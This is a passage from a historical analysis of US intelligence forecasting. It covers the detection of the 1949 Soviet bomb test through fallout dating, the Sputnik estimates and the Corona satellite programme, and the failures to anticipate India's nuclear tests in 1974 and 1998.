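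Analysts had to establish whether a bomb had produced the debris and when. Fission creates many radioactive isotopes, or variants of elements, in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64 days, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves roughly every 16 days. If R₀ is that ratio at the moment of the explosion and R is the ratio that chemists measure later, the age of the debris in days is approximately:

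t = 16·log₂(R₀/R)

If the ratio has fallen to half its original value, the debris is 16 days old. Chemists can repeat the calculation with other isotopes, and the ages should agree if a single explosion created them all. A reactor creates isotopes over weeks or months, so its debris would give a mixture of ages. Tracerlab's staff, who called the results "radioactive birthdays", dissolved the filters, separated out barium, zirconium and other elements, and found that the ages agreed.

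Rainwater independently confirmed the Soviet test. The Navy's air monitor in Washington picked up the debris on 10 September, and Navy chemists sampled the next rain three days later. The rain at Kodiak was far more radioactive, and the chemists later separated plutonium from it. AFOAT-1 concluded from the mixture of isotopes that the Soviet device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell around its core, very similar in design to the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, also analysed a sample and agreed that the debris was recent.

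By 16 September, while this work was under way, the Pentagon's Research and Development Board had ordered AFOAT-1 to stop spending. A panel of consultants appointed that spring had recommended cutting the programme's budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. AFOAT-1 persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, led a panel that included Oppenheimer. The panel reviewed the evidence and agreed that a bomb was the likely explanation. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, reported to the Defense Secretary on 22 September that an explosion had taken place between 26 and 29 August. He could place it only on "the Asiatic land mass", because the seismic and acoustic stations had apparently recorded nothing. Analysts later searched the acoustic records again and found weak signals from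 two stations, which pointed to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and a yield of about 20 kilotons.

Officials met on 23 September to plan the announcement, and some wanted a few more days for chemical analysis. A telephone call interrupted them with news that a rumour of the test was about to become public, and Truman issued his statement that day. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret, partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to build weapons faster, and he did not know that the Americans could detect it. Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, writes that later that year the Soviet agent Kim Philby, then at the British embassy in Washington, passed on an explanation of how they had detected it.

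### Why the forecasts were wrong

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for predicting the date of the first Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) used the declassified estimates to show that the office's predictions became more precise but less accurate over time.

| Date of estimate | Source | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group | Between 1950 and 1953 |
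| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

Three weeks after the explosion, while other officials were confirming the evidence for it, CIA analysts issued the last of these. Burr attributes this to how little their office had to do with scientific intelligence.

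The main error of analysts in Washington and London was to believe that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet programme back. The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, and the analysts estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys. By 1946, however, the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that were poor by American standards but good enough for a bomb.

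The CIA had evidence that should have made it question the surveys. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun producing very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Another source at the plant supplied shipping papers for three railway cars of calcium sent to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where Western agencies knew a team of German specialists was making uranium metal.

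Analysts did this arithmetic in 1947 and saw that it implied two large reactors. But they estimated from old surveys that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size, and concluded that the programme was going badly. They had trusted that estimate over a current report from inside the supply chain. Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them physicists and engineers, may have been uncomfortable with evidence from secret agents, while Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. The analysts could not have worked out the month of the test from the calcium, but it gave them good reason to move their estimate of the date earlier.

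They also engaged in a form of mirror-imaging by using the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they calculated that if the Soviet Union progressed as fast as the United States had, it could have a single bomb by January 1950 at the earliest. They treated that as the worst case, but the first Soviet test came four months before that date. Soviet scientists benefited from espionage, German expertise and published American reports. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

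The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but it covered the Soviet atomic programme only as part of a broader paper on weapons. It gave much of its attention to the Berlin blockade and the possibility of a communist election victory in Italy. However, it consistently told policymakers that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and historians have since found that advice sound.

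A few years later, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of RAND went back to the Soviet Union's scientific journals. When their Air Force study became public, Time wrote that they had found the journals "almost undisturbed in the Library of Congress". In 1940 two young Soviet physicists working in the Moscow subway were the first to prove that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which American experimenters had tried and failed to show. Leningrad had continental Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, only months after the American one. Ruggles and Kramish concluded that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb "took them so long".

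The journals were better evidence of ability than of timing. Open publication on atomic energy stopped with the war, so a careful reader in 1947 could not have learned how far the secret work had progressed. *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Kramish, 1957), a sequel to the first study, described a programme that nearly stopped after the German invasion and resumed on a small scale in 1943. CIA analysts had planned to rely on published papers but gave up when Soviet security made that impossible. The older papers could still have corrected the belief that Soviet physicists had started from nothing in 1945, and reading them would have taken very little effort.

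Detection succeeded because it did not depend on any of these judgements. Although Soviet police could keep agents out of a laboratory, they could not stop debris from drifting over the Pacific, where American aircraft flew freely. The network gave leaders reliable news of the bomb, but it was seriously limited because it could not warn them in advance. Its first evidence arrived five days after the explosion.

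### What changed after the test

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had not been surprised and had been wrong by only a few months. The chairman then read out the agency's estimate of mid-1953. Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, had already complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant the reasoning from prewar geology. The CIA abolished the Office of Reports and Estimates in late 1950, partly because of this failure and partly because the office had not foreseen the Korean War.

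AFOAT-1 did much better. It had struggled to pay for one detection method before September 1949, but after the discovery the Air Force got the resources it wanted for a full network of acoustic, seismic and radiological stations. The size of the increase in resources is hard to establish, because the Air Force refused for decades to declassify an official history of the unit's first six years. Some of the improvement showed when the Soviet Union tested its second bomb in September 1951. The first analysis got the date wrong by a day and missed the uranium-235 in the weapon, but the acoustic stations placed the test close to its actual location.

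The unit also began measuring krypton-85, a gas released during plutonium production, to estimate how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making. In the 1960s it installed air filters at American embassies, sometimes without telling the host government, and began monitoring Chinese and French tests as well. Satellites later photographed test sites. British and American analysts had also been reading the letters of German atomic scientists in the Soviet Union since 1946, and in 1951 they began reading those of all German scientists there.

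The new attention did not immediately produce better forecasts. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even by the end of 1951, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Early in 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and that April his advisers proposed a huge military build-up in a paper called NSC 68. The Soviet test and the communist victory in China were among the causes. According to the thesis *Nuisance to nemesis*, AFOAT-1's data then had an extraordinary influence on intelligence estimates, war plans and the growth of the American bomber force.

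### How much depended on Strauss

Popular accounts often credit Strauss with the detection system, and his memoirs are one of their main sources. According to Invention & Technology, the Central Intelligence Group took up the problem within a month of his question. Northrup and Rock date the group's interest to September 1946, when Vandenberg was its director. Prompted by General Curtis LeMay and another Air Force officer, Vandenberg proposed to Groves that the United States monitor the atmosphere continuously. Groves replied in December that the idea was feasible but needed more development, and that a military agency should take charge. In March 1947, before Strauss's question, Vandenberg asked the armed services and the AEC to form a planning committee. Northrup and Rock did not know whether Strauss had urged him to do so.

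In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt wrote instead that early success in tracing the German scientists was largely what encouraged the Air Force to begin its watch. His claim needs some caution because he had worked on nuclear intelligence himself and the other accounts do not mention this motive. The same reports may have persuaded the Air Force to prepare for a test without persuading the CIA that one was near.

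Strauss probably sped up the proposal, although the idea was not originally his. Agencies had discussed it in letters for months before he took it up, and five months after his question one service had a direct order. He helped find the money for the Sandstone trials. The next American tests were planned for 1951, so if the Air Force had missed Sandstone, it would have had no comparable chance to prove its method before the Soviet test. The Navy's rainwater project also grew out of his question.

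Other people were just as necessary later. Henriques answered the scientific objection, and Vandenberg, who became Air Force chief of staff in 1948, defended the programme when the Pentagon's scientists wanted to cut it. Without the network, British flights might still have found traces of the explosion. If they had not, the next opportunity would have been the second Soviet test, two years later.

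## Sputnik and the expansion that followed, 1955 to 1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1949 CIA analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came, but this time they predicted the right year, and the president knew of their forecast. The launch still alarmed the American public, and within months the government was spending far more on watching Soviet missiles.

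### What the CIA estimated, and when

In *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), a review of the declassified record for the CIA's journal, Ryan and Keeley concluded that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957, and that there was no intelligence failure. Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley belonged to the agency's History Staff (Code and Dagger, *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017), so they were judging their own employer. But they quote the documents at length, including some that weaken their conclusion.

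The American and Soviet governments announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Most of the judgements below came from the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence. A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal judgement issued on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies.

| Date | Source | Judgement |
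|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Richard Bissell, CIA | A small satellite is almost certainly feasible within three years, and the two countries are about equally capable |
| December 1955 | National Intelligence Estimate | The Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | Late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviets spare no cost |
| October 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | Able to launch in early 1957, and will try hard to be first |
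| March 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | Able to launch in 1957 |
| April 1957 | CIA current intelligence | Preparations under way for a launch, either of a missile or of a satellite |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, CIA director | Too little evidence to give the probability of any launch date |
| 17 July 1957 | CIA report of a Soviet scientist's remark | September or October |
| 30 September 1957 | CIA report from a conference in Washington | The satellite is "still undergoing tests" |

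Up to March 1957 the estimates were mostly judgements about what the Soviet Union could do. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that it "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite", only that they could. A post-mortem on the March estimate found that analysts had relied more on educated guesses than on hard facts. The CIA now says its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. An article that month did have a title referring to preparations for an "early launching", but its text was cautious, and a week later Dulles told the Pentagon that the information on timing was "very sketchy".

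The Soviets may not have had an exact launch date for Sputnik that intelligence agencies could have discovered. Sputnik's rocket, the R-7, was also the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Schultz, McDonald and Widlake (2012), in *National Reconnaissance*, report that engineers called off a launch in March 1957, and that the rocket failed to leave the ground in April, exploded in flight in May, and failed again in June. It first worked on 21 August. Until then, even its designer, Sergei Korolev, could not have known when it would carry a satellite.

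Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, remembered the evidence as much stronger. In an interview years later, she said that by May her unit had a launch window of 20 September to 4 October. In July she urged Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division of the scientific office, to circulate the information. He refused because it came from the Soviets, and she bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave those months. If Page was right about May, her sources were describing a plan that depended on a rocket that had not yet flown successfully. Either way, White's refusal seems to have kept good reports from the people who needed them.

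### Why the warning changed so little

President Eisenhower believed that a Soviet satellite was coming but did not think it mattered much which country was first. In the allocation model's terms, the CIA had persuaded him that p was high, but he still gave the satellite a low v. Bissell had warned in 1954 that the first country into orbit would gain prestige, and the National Security Council recorded the same view in May 1955. Herbert Scoville, who led the CIA's scientific office, repeated the argument to Dulles in April 1956.

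Eisenhower wanted satellite work to stay out of the way of the missile programme. He also wanted a visibly peaceful satellite to establish that any country could fly one over another's territory, a precedent that would later protect reconnaissance satellites. So his administration chose Vanguard, a Navy project with better instruments, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner. When Vanguard's costs rose in 1956, he told his advisers that he had never been notably enthusiastic about the programme but could not back out.

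Secrecy explains part of the public's surprise. Few members of Congress had heard the estimates. Senator Richard Russell said the CIA had kept senior members completely informed. But a CIA memo of January 1958 listed eight missile briefings to two committees in 1956 and 1957, and reported no record that anyone had mentioned the satellite estimate. At his press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower did not reveal that he had been warned, or that U-2 spy planes had given him reason to think the Soviet lead in missiles was small.

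Much of the warning was public. Schultz and colleagues cite a count of more than 20 Soviet announcements about going into space between 1951 and 1957, and the Soviet news agency reported the August missile test. American newspapers gave the test little space. Many Americans knew Soviet cars and consumer goods as shoddy and did not believe the country could build such a rocket. Sputnik was harder to doubt than the announcements because it passed over the United States several times a day, transmitting a signal.

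### What the United States already had

Western intelligence agencies had been giving Soviet missiles more attention for years before Sputnik. In 1950 the CIA had three analysts working on them. In 1953 a British aircraft photographed Kapustin Yar, the main Soviet test range. By early 1955 American stations in Turkey were tracking tests at the range by radar, although they could not detect failures on the launch pad. The CIA added new missile staffs that year, and an interagency committee on guided missiles began work in January 1956.

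The U-2, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began photographing Soviet territory in the summer of 1956. Its pictures soon undermined earlier fears of a large Soviet bomber force. The Air Force had estimated as many as 700 or 800 long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union never deployed more than about 150. Ryan and Keeley write that Dulles showed Eisenhower U-2 evidence of a second missile range, Tyuratam, in May 1957. Schultz and colleagues date the first photograph of the site to 5 August, which is more plausible because Eisenhower was still approving flights to look for it in May.

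The Air Force was also developing a reconnaissance satellite, Weapon System 117L (WS-117L). Defense Secretary Neil McElroy confirmed in a letter to Eisenhower that the Air Force had awarded the main contracts in October and November 1956. By then the idea was a decade old. *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance*, an official history released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that runs American spy satellites, puts the cost of nearly ten years of studies and modest development at less than $10 million.

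An Air Force chronology released by the NRO shows that WS-117L was short of money just before Sputnik. Its managers asked for $32.1 million for the 1957 fiscal year and at first received $3 million, which the Air Force later raised to $13.9 million. In February 1957 the Air Council, a group of senior Air Force officials, listed WS-117L among several vital programmes without enough money, according to another NRO record. The council left the decision to Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force. In March a general passed on Quarles's view that a "definite slow down" was in order. The project was not to attempt an orbital test before January 1960.

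### What Washington added after October 1957

Even after Sputnik, money for the satellite did not come immediately. On 10 October the managers of WS-117L asked for emergency authority to spend, because work would otherwise stop within weeks. Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, heard another briefing on 16 October but did not decide whether to speed up the project. In early February 1958, Eisenhower gave it the highest national priority, equal to that of ballistic missiles. In July the Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) told the Air Force to expect about $215 million for the 1959 fiscal year. That was more than fifteen times the 1957 figure, although it also covered flights carrying animals.

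The sudden increase caused new problems. The planned budget changed seven times between April and September 1958, and the Air Force chronology describes "indecision, instability, and rapid changes". By early 1959 ARPA had split the project into three: Sentry, a large reconnaissance satellite; Midas, which was to detect missile launches; and Discoverer, which was presented publicly as a series of experimental flights.

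Discoverer was the cover for Corona, a secret satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film back to earth in a capsule. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, sat on a board that Eisenhower had set up in January 1956 to review intelligence. According to the NRO's *CORONA*, they doubted that existing technology could scan pictures in orbit and transmit them with enough detail. In its regular report in October 1957, the board called for a system that could be ready sooner, and in December Killian and Land agreed with Bissell and others to make film return a separate crash programme. Eisenhower approved it on 7 February 1958, publicly ended the Air Force's version and secretly gave the work to the CIA.

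The CIA's April 1958 plan, *Project CORONA*, called for twelve satellites and a camera that could distinguish objects about 20 feet across. An earlier Air Force design might have been ready six months sooner, but its pictures would have been three times as coarse. Bissell's staff did not want to pay another four or five million dollars to develop both. They prepared a public cover story that the rockets carried laboratory animals.

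Officials first estimated the cost of CORONA at slightly over $30 million, including $7 million from the CIA for cameras and capsules. According to a March memo, NRO's *Project CORONA* (1959), the estimate rose to $49 million when they included the first-stage rockets, and to more than $60 million with a share of development costs. ARPA had meanwhile cut four of the twelve flights. The memo proposed restoring them and adding eight more, at a cost of $67.1 million, chiefly to look for ICBM launch sites still under construction.

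The CIA also reorganised its missile analysis. Outside experts told Dulles that the United States was two to three years behind the Soviet Union in experience with ballistic missiles, and urged him to bring in more technical skill and talk directly to American missile manufacturers. The agency formed a Guided Missiles Task Force of analysts, operations officers and technical staff. Requests for briefings on Soviet science rose immediately, and the agency's historians recorded that analysts were pleased people were reading their work.

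### The missile gap

More attention made the estimates worse at first, as it had after the 1949 test. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, by a committee of defence experts, warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a destructive surprise attack with ICBMs as early as 1959. In December a National Intelligence Estimate forecast 100 deployed Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and possibly 500 by mid-1961. The Washington Post published an account of the secret Gaither Report just before Christmas. Politicians and newspapers began to speak of a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead. A 1959 estimate gave a figure of 140 to 200 missiles, but according to Schultz and colleagues, the true number in 1961 was four.

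Analysts had seen a missile fly and had heard the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boast that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. They did not know how poorly the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik, worked as a weapon. It needed about 24 hours of preparation before launch, because its liquid oxygen could not stay in the tanks for long, and it depended on radio guidance stations every 500 kilometres along its route. Khrushchev cut back the deployment after delays in building the launch site at Plesetsk, in the north of the country.

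U-2 photographs could not settle how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed. Pilots had found none by the end of 1959, but by July 1960 they had covered only 13.6% of the area where the missiles might have been. If there were ten missile bases, each equally likely to be anywhere in that area, the chance that the flights would have missed all ten is 0.864¹⁰, or about 23%. With four bases, it is about 56%. The failure to find missiles was therefore some evidence against a large force, and probably stronger evidence than this calculation suggests, because pilots followed the railways that a base would need. Officials who feared a surprise attack could still reasonably refuse to rely on it.

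On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on its way to Plesetsk, and Eisenhower ended the flights. Corona's rockets, satellites and recovery equipment had by then failed repeatedly. After twelve failed missions and one successful test without film, a satellite launched on 18 August 1960 photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, using more film than all previous U-2 flights combined. The smallest objects visible in the first pictures were about 40 feet across, twice the planned size.

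By November 1960 analysts had Corona pictures of Plesetsk that showed only four operational missiles, but the scare continued because they wondered whether the rest were somewhere else. Two missions in July and August 1961 covered enough additional ground to convince them that they had not missed a large force. The next estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, ending an overestimate that had lasted almost four years.

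### How much of this Sputnik caused

Barry Posen, a political scientist, argued that armed forces rarely change without outside pressure, and that civilian leaders apply that pressure when they see a growing threat. A 2018 study applied his theory to the American intelligence agencies after Sputnik. It argued that before the launch the agencies, like Posen's armed forces, were closed, parochial and expert in an obscure technology, though they had fewer resources. It concluded that the theory explained a good deal. Outsiders alarmed by the Soviet Union examined the agencies' work, and this appears to have started the improvement in how the agencies collected and analysed information on Soviet missiles. The study defined innovation as a deliberate break with past practice, whether or not the results were better. That qualification matters because the estimates of 1957 to 1961 were inflated.

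Killian and Land fit the theory well, but their outside scrutiny began before Sputnik. Killian led a panel of scientists that reported to Eisenhower in February 1955. Land's group on that panel wrote that the United States knew "next to nothing" about Soviet long-range missiles, and the panel recommended reconnaissance aircraft and satellites. Bissell and Scoville applied some of the pressure from inside the CIA. Sputnik probably did more to make leaders act on the scrutiny than to start it.

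Historians also disagree about how much of Corona existed before Sputnik. According to the NRO's account, returning film by capsule was already part of WS-117L in January 1956. Dienesch (2016), in *Eyeing the Red Storm*, objects that most such claims rest on information from before the records were declassified, and that no historian has shown when the feature was added. The Air Force chronology first mentions it in a RAND proposal of November 1957. If it entered the programme then, Sputnik may have influenced the design as well as the budget.

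The August missile test could also explain the new money, since it was a more serious military event than Sputnik, but it had not persuaded Eisenhower to pay for Corona by October. On 16 September the Air Council approved going ahead with WS-117L as fast as good management allowed. The approval brought little money, and the managers were still asking for enough to avoid a stoppage when Sputnik was in orbit. Without Sputnik, the missile test might eventually have persuaded Eisenhower to fund Corona.

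Sputnik probably caused most of the rise in funding and priority in 1958, but very little of the technical groundwork. After the launch, Air Force managers estimated that full funding could bring WS-117L forward by six months to a year. The first successful Discoverer launch was on 28 February 1959, ten months before the old schedule's earliest date for any orbital test. If Corona had started a year later and met the same failures, the United States might have had no satellite photographs until the second half of 1961, more than a year after it lost the U-2.

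The decision in March 1957 to slow work on the WS-117L satellite looks more like a mistake than a sensible bet. There was a case for going slowly, because the satellite needed the same Atlas rocket as the American missile programme. But Killian's panel had described the shortage of evidence on Soviet missiles more than two years before Sputnik, and Eisenhower learned little new about those missiles from the launch.

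## India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998

The Soviet Union was the main American adversary in the 1940s and 1950s, so intelligence agencies had some reason to watch even its unproven weapons. They had much less reason to watch India, a poor democracy outside both Cold War blocs. India surprised the United States with an underground nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974, and again with a series of tests that began on 11 May 1998.

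The United States had known about India's nuclear programme long before the 1974 test. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) contains forty American documents on it, the earliest a CIA study from February 1958 that considered whether India might put its nuclear research to military use. In a formal estimate in 1965, American analysts noted that India might describe an underground test as peaceful, as it did in 1974. In March 1966 the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi to report any activity in remote areas that could be work on a test site. The plutonium for the 1974 test came from a research reactor near Bombay. Canada had designed the reactor, and the United States had sold India the heavy water for it. India had promised in writing to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody inspected it.

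### The warnings of 1972

Late in 1971, around the time of India's war with Pakistan, secret sources began telling American agencies that India would soon test a nuclear device. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified files, shows that the reports were consistent enough for the State Department to reassess India's intentions. In a secret note of 14 January, *India to Go Nuclear?* (1972), the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research judged that India could make 20 to 30 weapons and could easily test one in an abandoned mine or a similar site that would be hard to find. Because intelligence collection on the subject had only a "relatively modest priority", the bureau thought that an Indian effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed".

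The note also gave a reason for caring little about a test. It described one mainly as a display of Indian science and called its immediate strategic significance "negligible", in a passage that The Express Tribune quoted after the note became public. China was the only nuclear power India was likely to fight, and India was years away from being able to deter it. In the allocation model's terms, the note gave the test a sizeable p and a small v. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were occupied with Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing, and saw little value in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign.

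Officials from allied governments disagreed about whether India would test a nuclear device. In March and April 1972, Canadian and British officials saw no evidence that India had decided to test. The chairman of Canada's atomic energy agency, just back from India, told American diplomats there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran the Indian Atomic Energy Commission. In June, a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the State Department that India had decided to test a device in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the desert and nearly right about the decision, because work on the components had begun only weeks earlier. American officials discounted his account because it was not his ministry's official view.

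*SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972) includes the full text of the joint estimate that American intelligence agencies issued that August. Joseph Sisco, who headed the State Department's bureau for the Near East and South Asia, was briefing his superior for a White House meeting. The analysts put the chances of an Indian nuclear explosion during "the next several years" at "roughly even". (The National Security Archive describes this as even odds that India had already decided to test, which is a different claim.) The analysts thought the odds were high that India would test eventually. They also warned that a test could come as a surprise, because only a few people needed to know in advance and a device might be ready very soon after the order. Earlier rumours had wrongly predicted tests before the elections of March 1971, on Republic Day in January 1972 and before a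 peace conference with Pakistan that June.

Sisco advised his superior that the agencies already agreed on India's capabilities and intentions, so the meeting did not need to discuss them at length. Kissinger had ordered a study of what a test would mean for American interests. The State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, finished in September, repeated the even odds but took the consequences more seriously than the January note had. It called an Indian test a setback to non-proliferation that would make it easier for other countries to follow. Kissinger did not act on the study.

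### Twenty months of less reporting

George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme, conjectures that in September 1972 Gandhi approved final preparations for the explosion. American reporting on the subject declined the next month and did not recover before the test.

One good lead in that period came from John Pinajian, an Oak Ridge scientist who represented the American Atomic Energy Commission in India. He had Indian permission to run an experiment at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Bombay, but its director, Raja Ramanna, would not let him in. In April 1973 Pinajian told the American consul that India "may well have decided" to test. The consul thought the evidence impressionistic but agreed that the Indians did not want an American looking around, and the Secretary of State asked for more information. A month later Pinajian got some access and noticed that the staff responsible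 for experimental work were missing. Ramanna was helping to direct the explosives project at the time.

In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi reported that India's economic troubles had made an early test less likely than in previous years. It said it knew little about the government's internal debate and noted that the rumours of 1972 had stopped. The lack of rumours was weak evidence, because the agencies had been producing so little on the subject. Gandhi gave her final approval at about this time. According to The Wire, which cites Ramanna's autobiography, she overruled two of her closest political advisers, who doubted that the economy could withstand the consequences. The embassy had correctly identified an argument against the test, but could not know that Gandhi would reject it.

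### The post-mortem of July 1974

Within two months of the explosion, the Intelligence Community Staff, which worked for the Director of Central Intelligence, had reviewed the agencies' performance. *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) was released with large parts censored, but the main findings survive. The reviewers blamed the subject's low priority and found no "sense of urgency" in the agencies, which they thought may have reflected policymakers' attitudes. Analysts had written more about what India could do than about what it intended, and each group had assumed that the "other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence of Indian intentions.

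The failure to examine satellite photographs is harder to excuse, because a low priority explains why a subject gets few photographs but not why nobody looks at the ones already taken. One American agency ran the satellites and a separate centre examined the film. Analysts had requested and received specific photographs, but none of them asked the centre's interpreters to study them. The National Security Archive infers that these photographs covered the Thar Desert.

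The reviewers also criticised the 1972 estimate for "waffling" and said the evidence had supported odds of 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. The embassy disagreed. Its cable of twelve days after the explosion, the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions* (1974), said the estimate looked very good in retrospect. The difference in odds probably mattered less than either side thought, because officials could not have used either figure to work out when to expect a test. If "several years" means four and the risk is the same every month, even odds give a chance of about 1.4% in any one month (1 − 0.5^(1/48) ≈ 0.014), and odds of 60–40 raise it to 1.9%.

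### What changed after 1974

The agencies responded first with new estimates, and a month after the test they were again reporting on India's intentions. Analysts from several agencies finished *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974) on 19 June, and the CIA's director sent it to the White House three days later. His covering note, filed under the same title, mentions a CIA report of 18 June which confirmed that India was considering military uses but had not committed itself to a weapons programme.

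In August 1974, US intelligence agencies issued their first general estimate of the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. They wrongly predicted that India would probably start a secret programme to make a few weapons. The Indian government took no basic decision to produce them until the 1980s. US officials had also learned very little about the test's wider consequences. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*, written after the test, repeats almost word for word the 1972 study's view that a test would set back non-proliferation and would not by itself prompt other countries to follow, but would make it easier for them to do so.

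The agencies changed their priorities less than their estimates. The reviewers had asked for a "much higher priority" for nuclear proliferation. In July 1974 the official who had ordered the review proposed a committee to plan collection in key countries, and by January 1975 the agencies could list at least nine actions in response to the review's recommendations. But an October 1976 memorandum found that the recommendations had had little effect. The people who set collection priorities were still unsure how much policymakers cared about proliferation. In a study for the Defense Department, John Deutch, a chemist who later became CIA director, had also questioned whether the agencies were focused on it properly.

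The declassified files do not record how many analysts or collectors worked on India, so it is unknown whether their number grew. Some technical coverage continued. In 1981 CIA analysts read a published paper by three Indian scientists on how materials behave under extreme pressure and judged that the work was probably part of the explosives programme. The following year they reported on India's progress in separating isotopes with lasers. This work was competent but, like the earlier reporting, dealt with India's capabilities.

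### From detection in 1995 to surprise in 1998

In late 1995 American satellites detected India preparing a second nuclear test at Pokhran, the desert site it had used in 1974. Washington protested, and the test did not take place. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, notes that many observers credited the protest. In a January 1996 assessment, reported by Business Standard, American analysts wrote that Indian scientists might be pressing Prime Minister Narasimha Rao for a test.

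The protest and press leaks that followed this success showed Indian officials which signs the Americans were looking for, and in 1998 the organisers avoided them. American officials told the Associated Press that work at the site had probably stopped whenever satellites passed overhead, on orbits that were easy to predict. George Tenet, by then CIA director, told lawmakers that India had chosen a season of frequent sandstorms, which blocked the view of photographic satellites and covered vehicle tracks.

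The political signs were public. In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, formed a government after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 2 April Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to President Clinton that India was taking a giant step towards putting its nuclear policy into operation. On 13 April the CIA circulated a paper on the new government's problems and prospects that barely mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested no change of policy was imminent. Indian officials encouraged that view, and the State Department counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which they had said there were no immediate plans to test. Since only a small circle knew of the plans, some of these officials may have believed what they said.

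American analysts were examining Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert late on Sunday 10 May, when the first clear signs of a test appeared. India exploded the first devices of its 1998 series the next day.

### Admiral Jeremiah's review

Tenet (1998), in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, said of the failure, "We did not get it right. Period." He had asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to report on it within ten days. The report stayed secret, but Jeremiah explained its main findings to journalists on 2 June. Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had called the missed tests a "colossal failure". Shelby (1998), in *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby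 Comments on the Jeremiah Report*, described Jeremiah's critique as "tough but fair".

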